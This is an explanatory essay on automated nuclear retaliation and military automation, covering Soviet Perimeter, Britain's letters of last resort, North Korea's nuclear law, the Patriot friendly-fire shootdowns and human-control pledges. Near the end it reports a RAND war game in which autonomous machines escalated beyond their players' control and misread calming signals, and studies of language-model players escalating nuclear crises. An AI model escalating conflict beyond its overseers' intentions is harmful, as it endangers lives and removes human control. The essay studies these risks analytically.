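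Each side would have to be able to read the other's rule and be sure it was the one in use. Nuclear rivals can't do this, because they keep their launch software secret and would struggle to prove what it does. Hammond and colleagues say that mutual transparency between programs "has yet to find practical applications." States also may not know who committed first. A government that thinks it is binding itself first may have a rival that secretly did so years ago. The result is then the same as if both had committed at once.

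Rivals can still make some conditional commitments without reading each other's code. A machine that launches only after nuclear explosions on its owner's territory responds to an event that both sides can see. If both states own one, their commitments are compatible, because both machines can wait indefinitely. This is much safer than two machines built to launch unless their own side gets a disputed province.

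But each state now suffers from the other's mistakes. If each machine has a 0.5% chance per year of launching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental launch over fifty years is about 22% with one machine, 39% with two and 53% with three. One accidental launch would be enough to set off a second machine, because its sensors would detect real explosions. Hammond and colleagues warn more generally that commitments triggered by a few agents could spread through a network and do much more damage.

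## Whether states have automated nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to building a system that would retaliate automatically after detecting nuclear explosions on its territory. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 after about ten years of development. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, and they wanted a system that would still send the order. Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter needed the consent of a few officers in a bunker.

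### How Perimeter works

Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, described its logic to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who published the account in 2009. It has four steps:

1. A senior official switches Perimeter on in a crisis. Until then it is almost dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff, the military high command, still work. If the links work and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably still alive.
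4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

According to *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War, three officers in that bunker decide whether to fire the command rockets, which are modified long-range missiles that carry a radio transmitter instead of a nuclear warhead. The rockets fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, wrote in 1993 that bombers and submarines would receive the orders too, and that many land-based missiles could fire without any action by their crews. Soviet engineers tested the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and six tests were fully successful.

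On this account, Perimeter is automatic both before and after the officers' decision. Three officers could launch much of the Soviet arsenal, whereas an American order has to pass through launch crews at many separate sites. The three would also have little information, because they receive launch authority only after sensors have reported explosions and contact with Moscow has been lost. They therefore couldn't ask the people most likely to know whether the report was a mistake.

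### What former officials disagree about

In the early 1990s the American defence contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officers and officials about nuclear strategy. The National Security Archive later published the interviews. The interviewees contradicted one another on whether the system existed and how automatic it was, and some later accounts also conflict.

| Source | Did Soviet forces deploy it? | Who or what would make the last decision? |
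|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Yes | Sensors, once somebody had switched the system on in a crisis |
| Vitaly Katayev, Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | Yes, by the early 1980s | Not completely automatic; somebody had to activate it in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff | No, because automatic triggers were too dangerous and better warning made them unnecessary | – |
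| Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute | No, engineers designed it but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it | – |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 | Yes | Sensors and broken communication links, once somebody had switched it on |
| Yarynich and Hoffman, 2009 | Yes | Officers in a bunker |

Most of these accounts fit together if there were two designs. Engineers may have drawn up a fully automatic version, which the high command rejected, and then built one that left the decision to officers. Hoffman reports this sequence and says the Soviets thought the automatic design was "absolutely crazy". Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic" by 2007, and the researcher Pavel Podvig also says it needs a human decision before any launch.

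Korobushin, by contrast, described a system that would launch every missile by itself, yet according to Surikov, Korobushin advised Akhromeyev to reject such a system. He may have been describing the design rather than the system the missile forces received. No outsider has inspected Perimeter, so the evidence for the three officers depends on interviews, though Yarynich had worked on the system himself.

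Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, said in 2011 that the system was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In the summer of 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but gave no evidence about how the system works. Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

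### A system for holding fire

The usual explanation for Perimeter is that American submarine missiles became accurate enough to threaten the Soviet leadership. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to use against anything smaller than a city, but Trident missiles could hit command bunkers, and a submarine near the coast could leave Soviet leaders less than three minutes' warning. If those leaders died before giving an order, the missiles in Soviet silos might never receive one. This explanation concerns the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate rather than its willingness to do so.

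Yarynich said Perimeter was also meant to discourage a hasty launch. A leader who saw an alarm could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real and killed him. Without it, he might launch immediately for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. The Russian space historian Alexander Zheleznyakov told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

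Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a leader values revenge for a real attack at 20, on the scale where the destruction of his country is a loss of 100. If he doesn't launch before the missiles land, he will have no later chance. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war and costs 100. Let *s* be his estimate of the chance that the alarm is real. He launches if

20*s* > 100(1 − *s*),

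which means that he has to be more than 83% sure. Now give him a Perimeter that will retaliate for a real attack nine times out of ten, even if he waits. Launching at once improves his chance of revenge by only a tenth, so the 20 becomes 2, and he has to be more than 98% sure.

Yarynich worried that leaders would fire too soon, and Thompson concluded that the Soviets had built Perimeter to deter themselves. The commitment problem is a different concern, that leaders might not retaliate after an attack.

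Secrecy suits this purpose much better than it suits a threat, because Perimeter could reassure a Soviet leader without any American knowing about it. Blair publicly described the system only in 1993, eight years after it entered service and two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Perimeter's secrecy is weak evidence of Soviet motives, since the Soviet military kept nearly everything secret and had good reason to hide the location of the bunkers and antennas. There is also no evidence that Perimeter ever calmed anyone in a crisis. Still, the best-known example of automated retaliation is a poor example of a state binding itself to make a threat believable, because Perimeter left the last decision to people and the Soviets didn't tell the enemy about it.

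### American rockets and British letters

The United States also had command rockets. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Officers would record a launch order in the transmitter and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the order to any forces within range. The system did the same job as Perimeter's rockets, but it had no mechanism for transferring launch authority to the crew based on sensor readings.

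The Americans planned for the possible death of their leaders in other ways. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force always had a general in the air aboard a command aircraft, safe from an attack on headquarters. Until 1968, the Americans also had the Furtherance orders, which called for an "automatic" response if the president died but relied on officers at every step.

For nuclear retaliation, Britain still relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of its four missile submarines. Each crew locks its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One of the reported checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the commander. When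 a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

The prime minister can't change the decision in her letter once the commander reads it, since she is presumably dead by then. But the letter doesn't bind her to a threat. She can say publicly that she would retaliate and write the opposite, and nobody will find out unless deterrence fails. In 2016 a member of Parliament asked Theresa May whether she was prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes, and added that the whole point of a deterrent was for enemies to know it. Her letters may or may not have ordered retaliation.

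The British prime minister's letter to submarine commanders may deter an enemy who doesn't know whether it orders retaliation. In the attack game, a 33% chance of retaliation would deter an attacker who stood to gain 50 from an unanswered attack, and it would be rash to assume that the chance of the letter ordering retaliation is much lower. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have given the order if it had become necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Automated retaliation is less useful to a state whose leaders are willing to give that order. Britain's submarines also remove the need to retaliate quickly, because a commander at sea can spend hours or days confirming that the government is gone.

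### North Korea's "automatic" strike

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had gone further than any of these states. According to *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026), a Fox News story based on a report in The Telegraph, the revised constitution required nuclear retaliation if Kim Jong Un was assassinated.

The sentence behind the story comes from North Korea's nuclear policy law, not its constitution. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quotes the sentence and attributes it to Article 3 of that law. It matches, almost word for word, a clause in the state news agency's translation of the law when it was passed in September 2022. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* distinguishes the law from the constitution in the body of the article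 but conflates them in the headline.

The nuclear article in the constitution is Article 89. The table sets it, as South Korean sources have published it, beside the law.

| | Nuclear forces law, September 2022 | Constitution, revised March 2026, Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands nuclear forces | Kim, who has "all decisive powers" | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission |
| Trigger | An attack that puts the command system "in danger" | None stated |
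| What happens | A strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance | Kim may delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons |
| Role of other people | A command organisation of Kim's appointees assists him from decision to execution | The command organisation can receive the delegated authority |

Article 89 as quoted does not contain the word "automatically". Translations differ on whether Kim "may" or "should" delegate, and the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "may" in its table of the text but "should" in its discussion. An obligation to delegate would be a stronger commitment, but it would still give the decision to other people. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that North Korea's official portal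 posted the full constitution in November 2026. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the posted text matches the version Seoul had obtained earlier.

The constitution lets Kim delegate, and the 2022 law orders the automatic strike, but the law may not describe a machine. Its wording would be hard to program because, although sensors can detect an explosion, somebody has to judge whether an attack has put a command system in danger. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on the North Korea website 38 North, acknowledges that the clause sounds like Perimeter but argues that the command organisation's role suggests "humans in the loop". It expects something simpler, such as an order that Kim records in advance for officers to carry out if he is killed. It also suggests that Kim might store warheads and missiles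 separately, under different commanders, to prevent unauthorised use, in which case people would have to assemble the weapons before a computer could launch them.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert, took a similar view when the law came out. He said in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) that a technical system like the Dead Hand seemed unlikely for the moment. He expected organisational steps instead, such as a senior party official confirming Kim's death and thereby authorising the launch.

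None of this rules out a secret automated retaliation system. In 2026 Kim also told a party congress to develop artificial intelligence for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but nothing public connects that instruction to nuclear launch. The word "automatic" is weak evidence by itself, because American planners used it for orders that only people could carry out.

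The clause addresses a real commitment problem. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plans include strikes on the North's missiles and possibly its leaders if an attack seems imminent. If Kim died, his successor could decide not to retaliate in order to stay alive. 38 North sees this as the weakness in naming a successor. A prepared order that nobody is supposed to reconsider is meant to reassure Kim and worry Seoul. Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea announced its arrangement, which is what a state would do to deter an attack on its leader.

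Announcing automatic retaliation in a law does little to make the threat credible. Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the legislature that passed the law is largely symbolic and unlikely to stop the government from changing course. The threat depends on whether Kim's order would reach his officers and whether they would obey it after his death. If Kim doubted that the order would reach them, he would have more reason to use his weapons before he lost them.

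Analysts disagree about whether the constitution changed anything. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never mentioned delegation in this context before, and suspects that Kim wants his increasingly dispersed weapons to remain usable after a strike on the capital. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitutional article very probably just publicises plans that have existed for years. If the article did change something, it moved away from automation, because an organisation with delegated authority can decide whether to fire, whereas under the 2022 clause a strike "shall" follow.

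Several commentators link the revision to the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. The killing may explain why Kim wanted delegation in the constitution a few weeks later, but it can't explain the 2022 clause.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American nuclear strategy specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, were shortening the time between detection and impact, and that a president might soon have too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed that the United States consider an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces.

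The argument is mainly about being able to retaliate in time, though a guaranteed response would also be harder for an enemy to doubt. The phrase "predetermined response decisions" could describe very different machines. One might launch as soon as its sensors reported missiles, so false alarms like NORAD's in 1979 and 1980 could set it off. Another might send an order the president had chosen beforehand, but only if explosions had occurred and the president was dead. The second machine would be close to Furtherance, with software in place of the officers.

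The proposal was poorly received. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said weeks later that nobody was a stronger advocate of military AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien's reply in War on the Rocks, argued that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their case in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

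One objection to automating retaliation is that the United States already has missile submarines at sea, which don't have to fire within minutes. If the president and the silo missiles were gone, a surviving successor could still order the submarines to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are no use if no order reaches them. But more successors in more places and better radios would address that problem, and the Air Force took this approach when it kept a general in the air for 29 years. A machine that chose the response would add a risk of accidental war to a force that already deters all-out attack.

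### Reiter's case that states keep their hands free

Dan Reiter thinks this reluctance is general. In *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states do not create risks of uncontrolled escalation to make their commitments believable. They try to control such risks, because they want to keep the choice of whether to go to war. If he is right, they also won't let computers start wars. His evidence is that hardly any war since 1945 has begun through inadvertent escalation, and that in the few that did, nobody had created the risk on purpose. He also examines the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Cuba, the standard examples of brinkmanship, and finds that leaders worked hard to stay in control.

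The count of wars is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schelling's brinkmanship requires only small risks of war, and small risks usually don't lead to war. If governments had deliberately run a 5% risk of war in each of ten crises, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none had led to war. Leaders' behavior during the crises is better evidence, since working to reduce the risk suggests that a leader didn't want it, although a leader could also want some risk and fear a larger one.

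Perimeter is a harder test of Reiter's argument, because the Soviet Union did build a system that could take the decision to retaliate away from its leaders. In most respects, though, it supports him. The high command seems to have considered and rejected full automation. Someone has to switch the system on, it shuts down if the General Staff is still in contact, and officers make the final decision. It also can't lead a state into what Reiter calls the wrong war, because it acts only after nuclear weapons have exploded on that state's soil.

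Some of the record fits his argument less well. A Soviet leader who had switched Perimeter on and then died could no longer stop his officers from launching after an accident or an unauthorised strike. Eisenhower let air defence commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him, at a time when a mistake by one of them could have started a nuclear exchange. Under Furtherance, the United States would have attacked China whether or not China was involved in the war. States have therefore given up control when they feared losing the ability to respond, but to officers rather than to machines. The United States later took much of that control back.

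The public record also cannot rule out a fully automated system. Outsiders learned about Perimeter years after it was built, and a state that had completely automated a launch would have at least as much reason to hide it.

### Which states would be tempted

Horowitz expects dangerous automation where states have little confidence in their second-strike forces, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be more tempted than others. He also points to Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional weapons and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Vladimir Putin announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, in 2018, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

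A person can still decide when to launch an uncrewed weapon, so it differs from an automated launch system. But it has no crew who might notice on the way that something was wrong.

The record supports part of Horowitz's thesis. Britain has far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had, but its submarines are hard to find, and it relies on a handwritten letter instead of an automated system. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, some of them also on submarines, but still built Perimeter because it doubted that anyone would be alive to give the order. Confidence in a second strike therefore has to include confidence in the command system, not just in the number of missiles that would survive. North Korea has reason to doubt both its weapons and its command system. Its language about automatic retaliation is the most emphatic of any nuclear state, but it apparently has not built a system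 to carry it out.

North Korea's type of government may help explain that. Horowitz argues that autocrats could find automation attractive because they distrust their own soldiers, and fewer people between the leader and the weapons means fewer who might disobey. Kim seems to distrust his generals, whom he replaces much more often than his father and grandfather did. But instant automated retaliation would require assembled, ready-to-fire weapons at bases that those generals run. An autocrat who keeps warheads locked away from missiles for fear of a coup can't also have instant retaliation. He has to decide whether he fears a coup or a foreign strike more, and his choice could change if foreign strikes on leaders became common.

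It could also change because of AI in other countries. Horowitz describes how drones and software might follow mobile missile launchers in close to real time, and how sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. He doubts that this would allow a disarming strike, because an attacker would have to find nearly every launcher at once, send the locations to its weapons and hit the targets before they moved. However, the fear that its forces have become visible is enough to make a government start looking for a faster way to use them.

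Such a government might also trust the technology too much. In Horowitz's account, users tend to overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the danger is greatest while users still overrate it. Most militaries have a safeguard against this, because they test their systems heavily and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. But a state that expected to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war would have the strongest reason to skip the tests.

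## Speed as another reason for automatic military responses

Warships have carried guns that can fire without a human order since around 1980. Navies bought them because an incoming missile may hit before the crew can react, not to make a threat believable. A captain whose ship is under attack will want to shoot down the missile when it arrives, so there is no commitment problem for automation to solve.

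A weapon that fires at anything matching a stored rule may therefore exist because people are too slow, or because an enemy doubts that people would fire. Weapons built for these two reasons can look alike from the outside, but their owners have reason to treat them differently.

| | If people are too slow | If an enemy doubts they would act |
|---|---|---|
| Would the owner want to act at the time? | Yes | Perhaps not |
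| How long could the decision take? | Seconds or minutes | Possibly hours |
| Does the owner publicise the rule? | No, since an enemy could use it to evade the system | Yes, since the enemy has to know it |
| Does the owner keep an override? | Yes, if anyone would have time to use it | No, or only a costly one |
| What if crews could react faster? | The owner would need the machine less | The owner would need it just as much |

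Publicity and overrides are imperfect evidence of whether a system was automated for speed or for commitment. Governments advertise missile defences to discourage attacks and win export orders, and a gun that fires within two seconds may have an override that nobody could use in time. The time available for the decision is a better guide, because slow human reactions are no reason to automate a decision that could wait for hours. Even then, the motive may not be commitment. Perimeter waited up to an hour, and its designers seem to have worried mainly that nobody would be alive to give the order.

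### What a ship's crew sets beforehand

A missile flying a few metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, it arrives 83 seconds later. At 900 metres per second it takes 28 seconds. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence, has a range of about two kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in under seven seconds and the faster one in just over two.

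In automatic mode, the Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at any object whose speed and course match its settings. The crew can instead require a person to approve firing, or order the gun to hold fire. The gun cannot check whether a target is friendly. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members survived.

Aegis, the American system that links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, gives its crew more time and more choices. The crew writes rules beforehand about the speed, altitude, course and other features of a threat, and chooses how much to automate. In the least automated mode, a person selects every target and orders every launch. In the most automated mode, the system launches at anything that fits the rules unless someone intervenes, for example by turning a key that blocks all launches. The crew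 can change the rules or the mode at any time.

Leaving the decision to people doesn't make it safe at these speeds. In July 1988 the captain of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, ordered his crew to fire on an aircraft approaching from Iran. It was an airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew had reported it descending towards them. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

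### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a land-based American air defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system launches unless an operator stops it (CNAS, 2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

One was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. A battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Because such missiles home in on radars, the battery's crew thought it was heading for them. Caplin (2004), in a ministerial statement to Parliament, said the crew followed their rules for self-defence.

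The inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. It also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the two men on board to be working normally.

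Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating without its usual links to other units, which FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode". People still made the decision to fire. They had about one minute, and the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

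The other was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April, killing the pilot. By later accounts, a commander ordered the launchers made ready while officers considered what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire them.

Crews might accept such risks partly because failing to fire could be much deadlier. According to slides from a course on the Patriot, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose the figures are 1,000 and 10. Firing then saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because one type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of only three or four minutes, according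 to the slides.

But friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. Before anyone looked at the radar data, the chance that a given object was a missile was about 0.02%, far below the 1% threshold. A classification rule has to be very selective to raise that chance above the threshold. The Tornado met the criteria of a broad rule, which might have suited a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

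The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the war were against friendly forces, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

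SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board thought the Patriot had too much autonomy and wanted operators to have more say in choosing targets. That would have helped most in the F/A-18 case. The operators who fired on the Tornado already controlled the decision, but they needed more information and a better reason to wait. The recommendation is also evidence that the Patriot was automated for speed rather than to make a threat credible. More operator control improves a missile defence, but it would weaken a machine meant to convince an enemy that nobody could stop it.

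### Pressure to strike first

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz considered what might happen if autonomous weapons spread beyond these defensive uses. He focused on faster operations and reduced human control over battlefield choices, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk based on the same work. Both features could affect arms races, deterrence and the pressure to attack early in a crisis.

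A simple model shows where that pressure comes from. Suppose a state loses *a* in a war that it starts and *b* in a war that its rival starts, with *b* larger because the rival gets in the first blow. Peace costs nothing. If the state thinks there is a chance *x* that its rival is about to attack, it does better to strike first when

*xb* > *a*.

With slow forces, striking first might matter little, so *a* might be 40 and *b* 50. The state then strikes only if it is more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. If fast autonomous weapons could destroy much of the other side's force before it responded, *a* might fall to 20 and *b* rise to 80, and being 25% sure would be enough for the state to strike. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

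Speed can also make a state more cautious. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed might bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat, and a government unsure which to expect may prefer to keep the peace. The pressure for speed is greatest when both sides think whoever moves first will win.

Autonomy is also hard to signal because, as Horowitz (2026) notes, other states can't directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. A navy might declare a blockade and announce that its uncrewed ships will automatically sink anything that crosses a line. The enemy can't see whether the ships are following a stored rule or waiting for a radio order, so it may think the announcement is a bluff.

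This uncertainty weakens the threat but doesn't reduce the pressure for speed. A rival that can't rule out instant reactions has to plan for them, even if the navy promises that a person controls every shot.

Speed supports the sixth premise of the commitment argument better than commitment itself does. That premise is that automation by one state gives its rivals reason to automate. In the game of chicken, a state gains nothing by binding itself after its rival has visibly done so. But if a rival's defences react in one second and the state's own take thirty, the state has an obvious reason to catch up.

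Fast conventional war could affect nuclear forces too. Horowitz warns that leaders who fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons may turn to launch on warning or pre-delegation. He adds that they may not, because nuclear plans already allow for conventional defeat. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says, much as Lin does, that autonomous systems could give leaders more time in a crisis if used properly.

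### A war game with autonomous forces

RAND explored these problems in a war game, which Yuna Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says her team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

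They had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the human players didn't expect and failed to control. RAND's report attributes some of the inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed, and adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

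The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve and commitment. This is some of the most direct evidence that people who have autonomous weapons will use them to make threats, because the players chose to make an automated threat, while the respondents in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey only reacted to one.

Yet the game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This may be because a government that loses soldiers has more reason to fight on than one that loses drones, which is the logic of a tripwire force. A state that replaces its crews with machines may remove a person who could hold back, but it may also lose the pressure to fight that casualties would create.

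A single exploratory game can't show how much of the escalation came from speed. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the scenario many times, sometimes with slower, human-run forces. The machines' behaviour also depended partly on how the designers set up the game, and players who signal resolve by changing a setting don't face real consequences. RAND recommended running more games.

Recent studies with language models fill little of this gap. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and argue that researchers still don't know what makes such players escalate. In turn-based games like Payne's, each side waits for the other to move, so these games can show what a model chooses but not what happens when one side's weapons act before the other side's leaders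 have heard about it.

### The flash crash of 2010

Fast automatic systems have already interacted in a way that nobody planned in the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Regulators later traced the fall to a fund manager's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

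Following their instructions, other traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the first program, also following its instructions, sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

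Weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose two rivals each program their border defences to answer any attack with 20% more firepower than they received, a rule that may look restrained on its own. After thirteen replies, the firing would be more than ten times as heavy as at the start (1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7). Those replies would take more than two hours if people spent ten minutes on each, giving leaders time to telephone each other, but only thirteen seconds if each reply took one second.

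Neither state could find this problem by testing its own system, however thoroughly, because it doesn't have the other's software. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could test or truly foresee how two adversaries' systems would interact. Hammond and colleagues make the broader complaint that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the stock-trading comparison to automated retaliation. These are arguments by analogy, since no such war has happened, and the analogy is limited because a sell order takes effect almost at once, while ships and missiles need time to arrive.

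The crash began to reverse when the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Every order in that market passed through a single exchange, which could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment. Warring states have no such institution. In a battle, one side would have to pause first and trust the other to do the same. If it programmed its weapons to pause automatically, an enemy that knew the rule could attack during the pause. A pause also can't stop a missile already in flight unless someone can disable it, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

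### How much automation commitment explains

The commitment argument explains very few of the automatic weapons that armed forces are known to operate. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are automated because missiles are fast, and their crews keep as much control as time allows. Jamming is another reason to automate, because a drone that can recognise its target can finish an attack after losing its radio link. That ability is useful whether or not the drone's owner wants to threaten anybody.

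Most current military uses of AI are even further from an automatic threat. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". American forces had recently used AI to help analyze intelligence and plan for operations in Iran.

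Commitment has more to do with how states might use automatic systems they acquired for other reasons. A captain who leaves her ship's defences in automatic mode in a crowded strait may only want to survive a surprise attack, but any pilot who knows about the setting has reason to keep his distance. A government could use this deterrent effect in a crisis, as the players in RAND's game did. Its enemy would already know that it owned the system for ordinary reasons, and might only need convincing that it was switched on.

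## Rules and technical measures for keeping human control

A government that promises never to automate a nuclear launch has its own commitment problem. The promise is easy to keep when tensions are low, because few governments would want an automated launch system then, but in a crisis, leaders who fear that an attack will kill them before they can retaliate have a reason to break it.

Suppose, on the scale where a country's destruction is a loss of 100, that owning a retaliation machine costs a state 1 and that breaking its promise costs another 2 in lost trust. If the machine would remove a chance *h* of destruction, the state keeps its promise only while

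100*h* < 3,

which means while *h* is below 3%. A leader who thought the machine would remove a 10% chance of destruction would keep the promise only if breaking it cost more than 9.

A state that has never built an automated launch system can't break a promise not to use one on short notice, because it couldn't design, wire and test the system during a two-week crisis. A state with a finished but inactive system could break the promise with one order. A rule against building these systems should therefore hold better than a rule against switching them on. Most existing promises concern who makes the decision, and don't ban either building the systems or switching them on.

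### What governments have promised

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, but they did not define "critical", so a government could decide that software for ranking alarms is not critical.

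Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in Peru in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The agreement doesn't cover the information behind that decision. Even so, it was hard to reach. At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

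In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision. Although it is law, the section only states a policy, using "should" instead of "shall" and setting no penalty. A government lawyer could also argue that a retaliation machine complies with it, because the president decides to switch the machine on and an officer turns a key to do so. A launch system that follows three if-then rules might not count as AI, in which case the section would not cover it.

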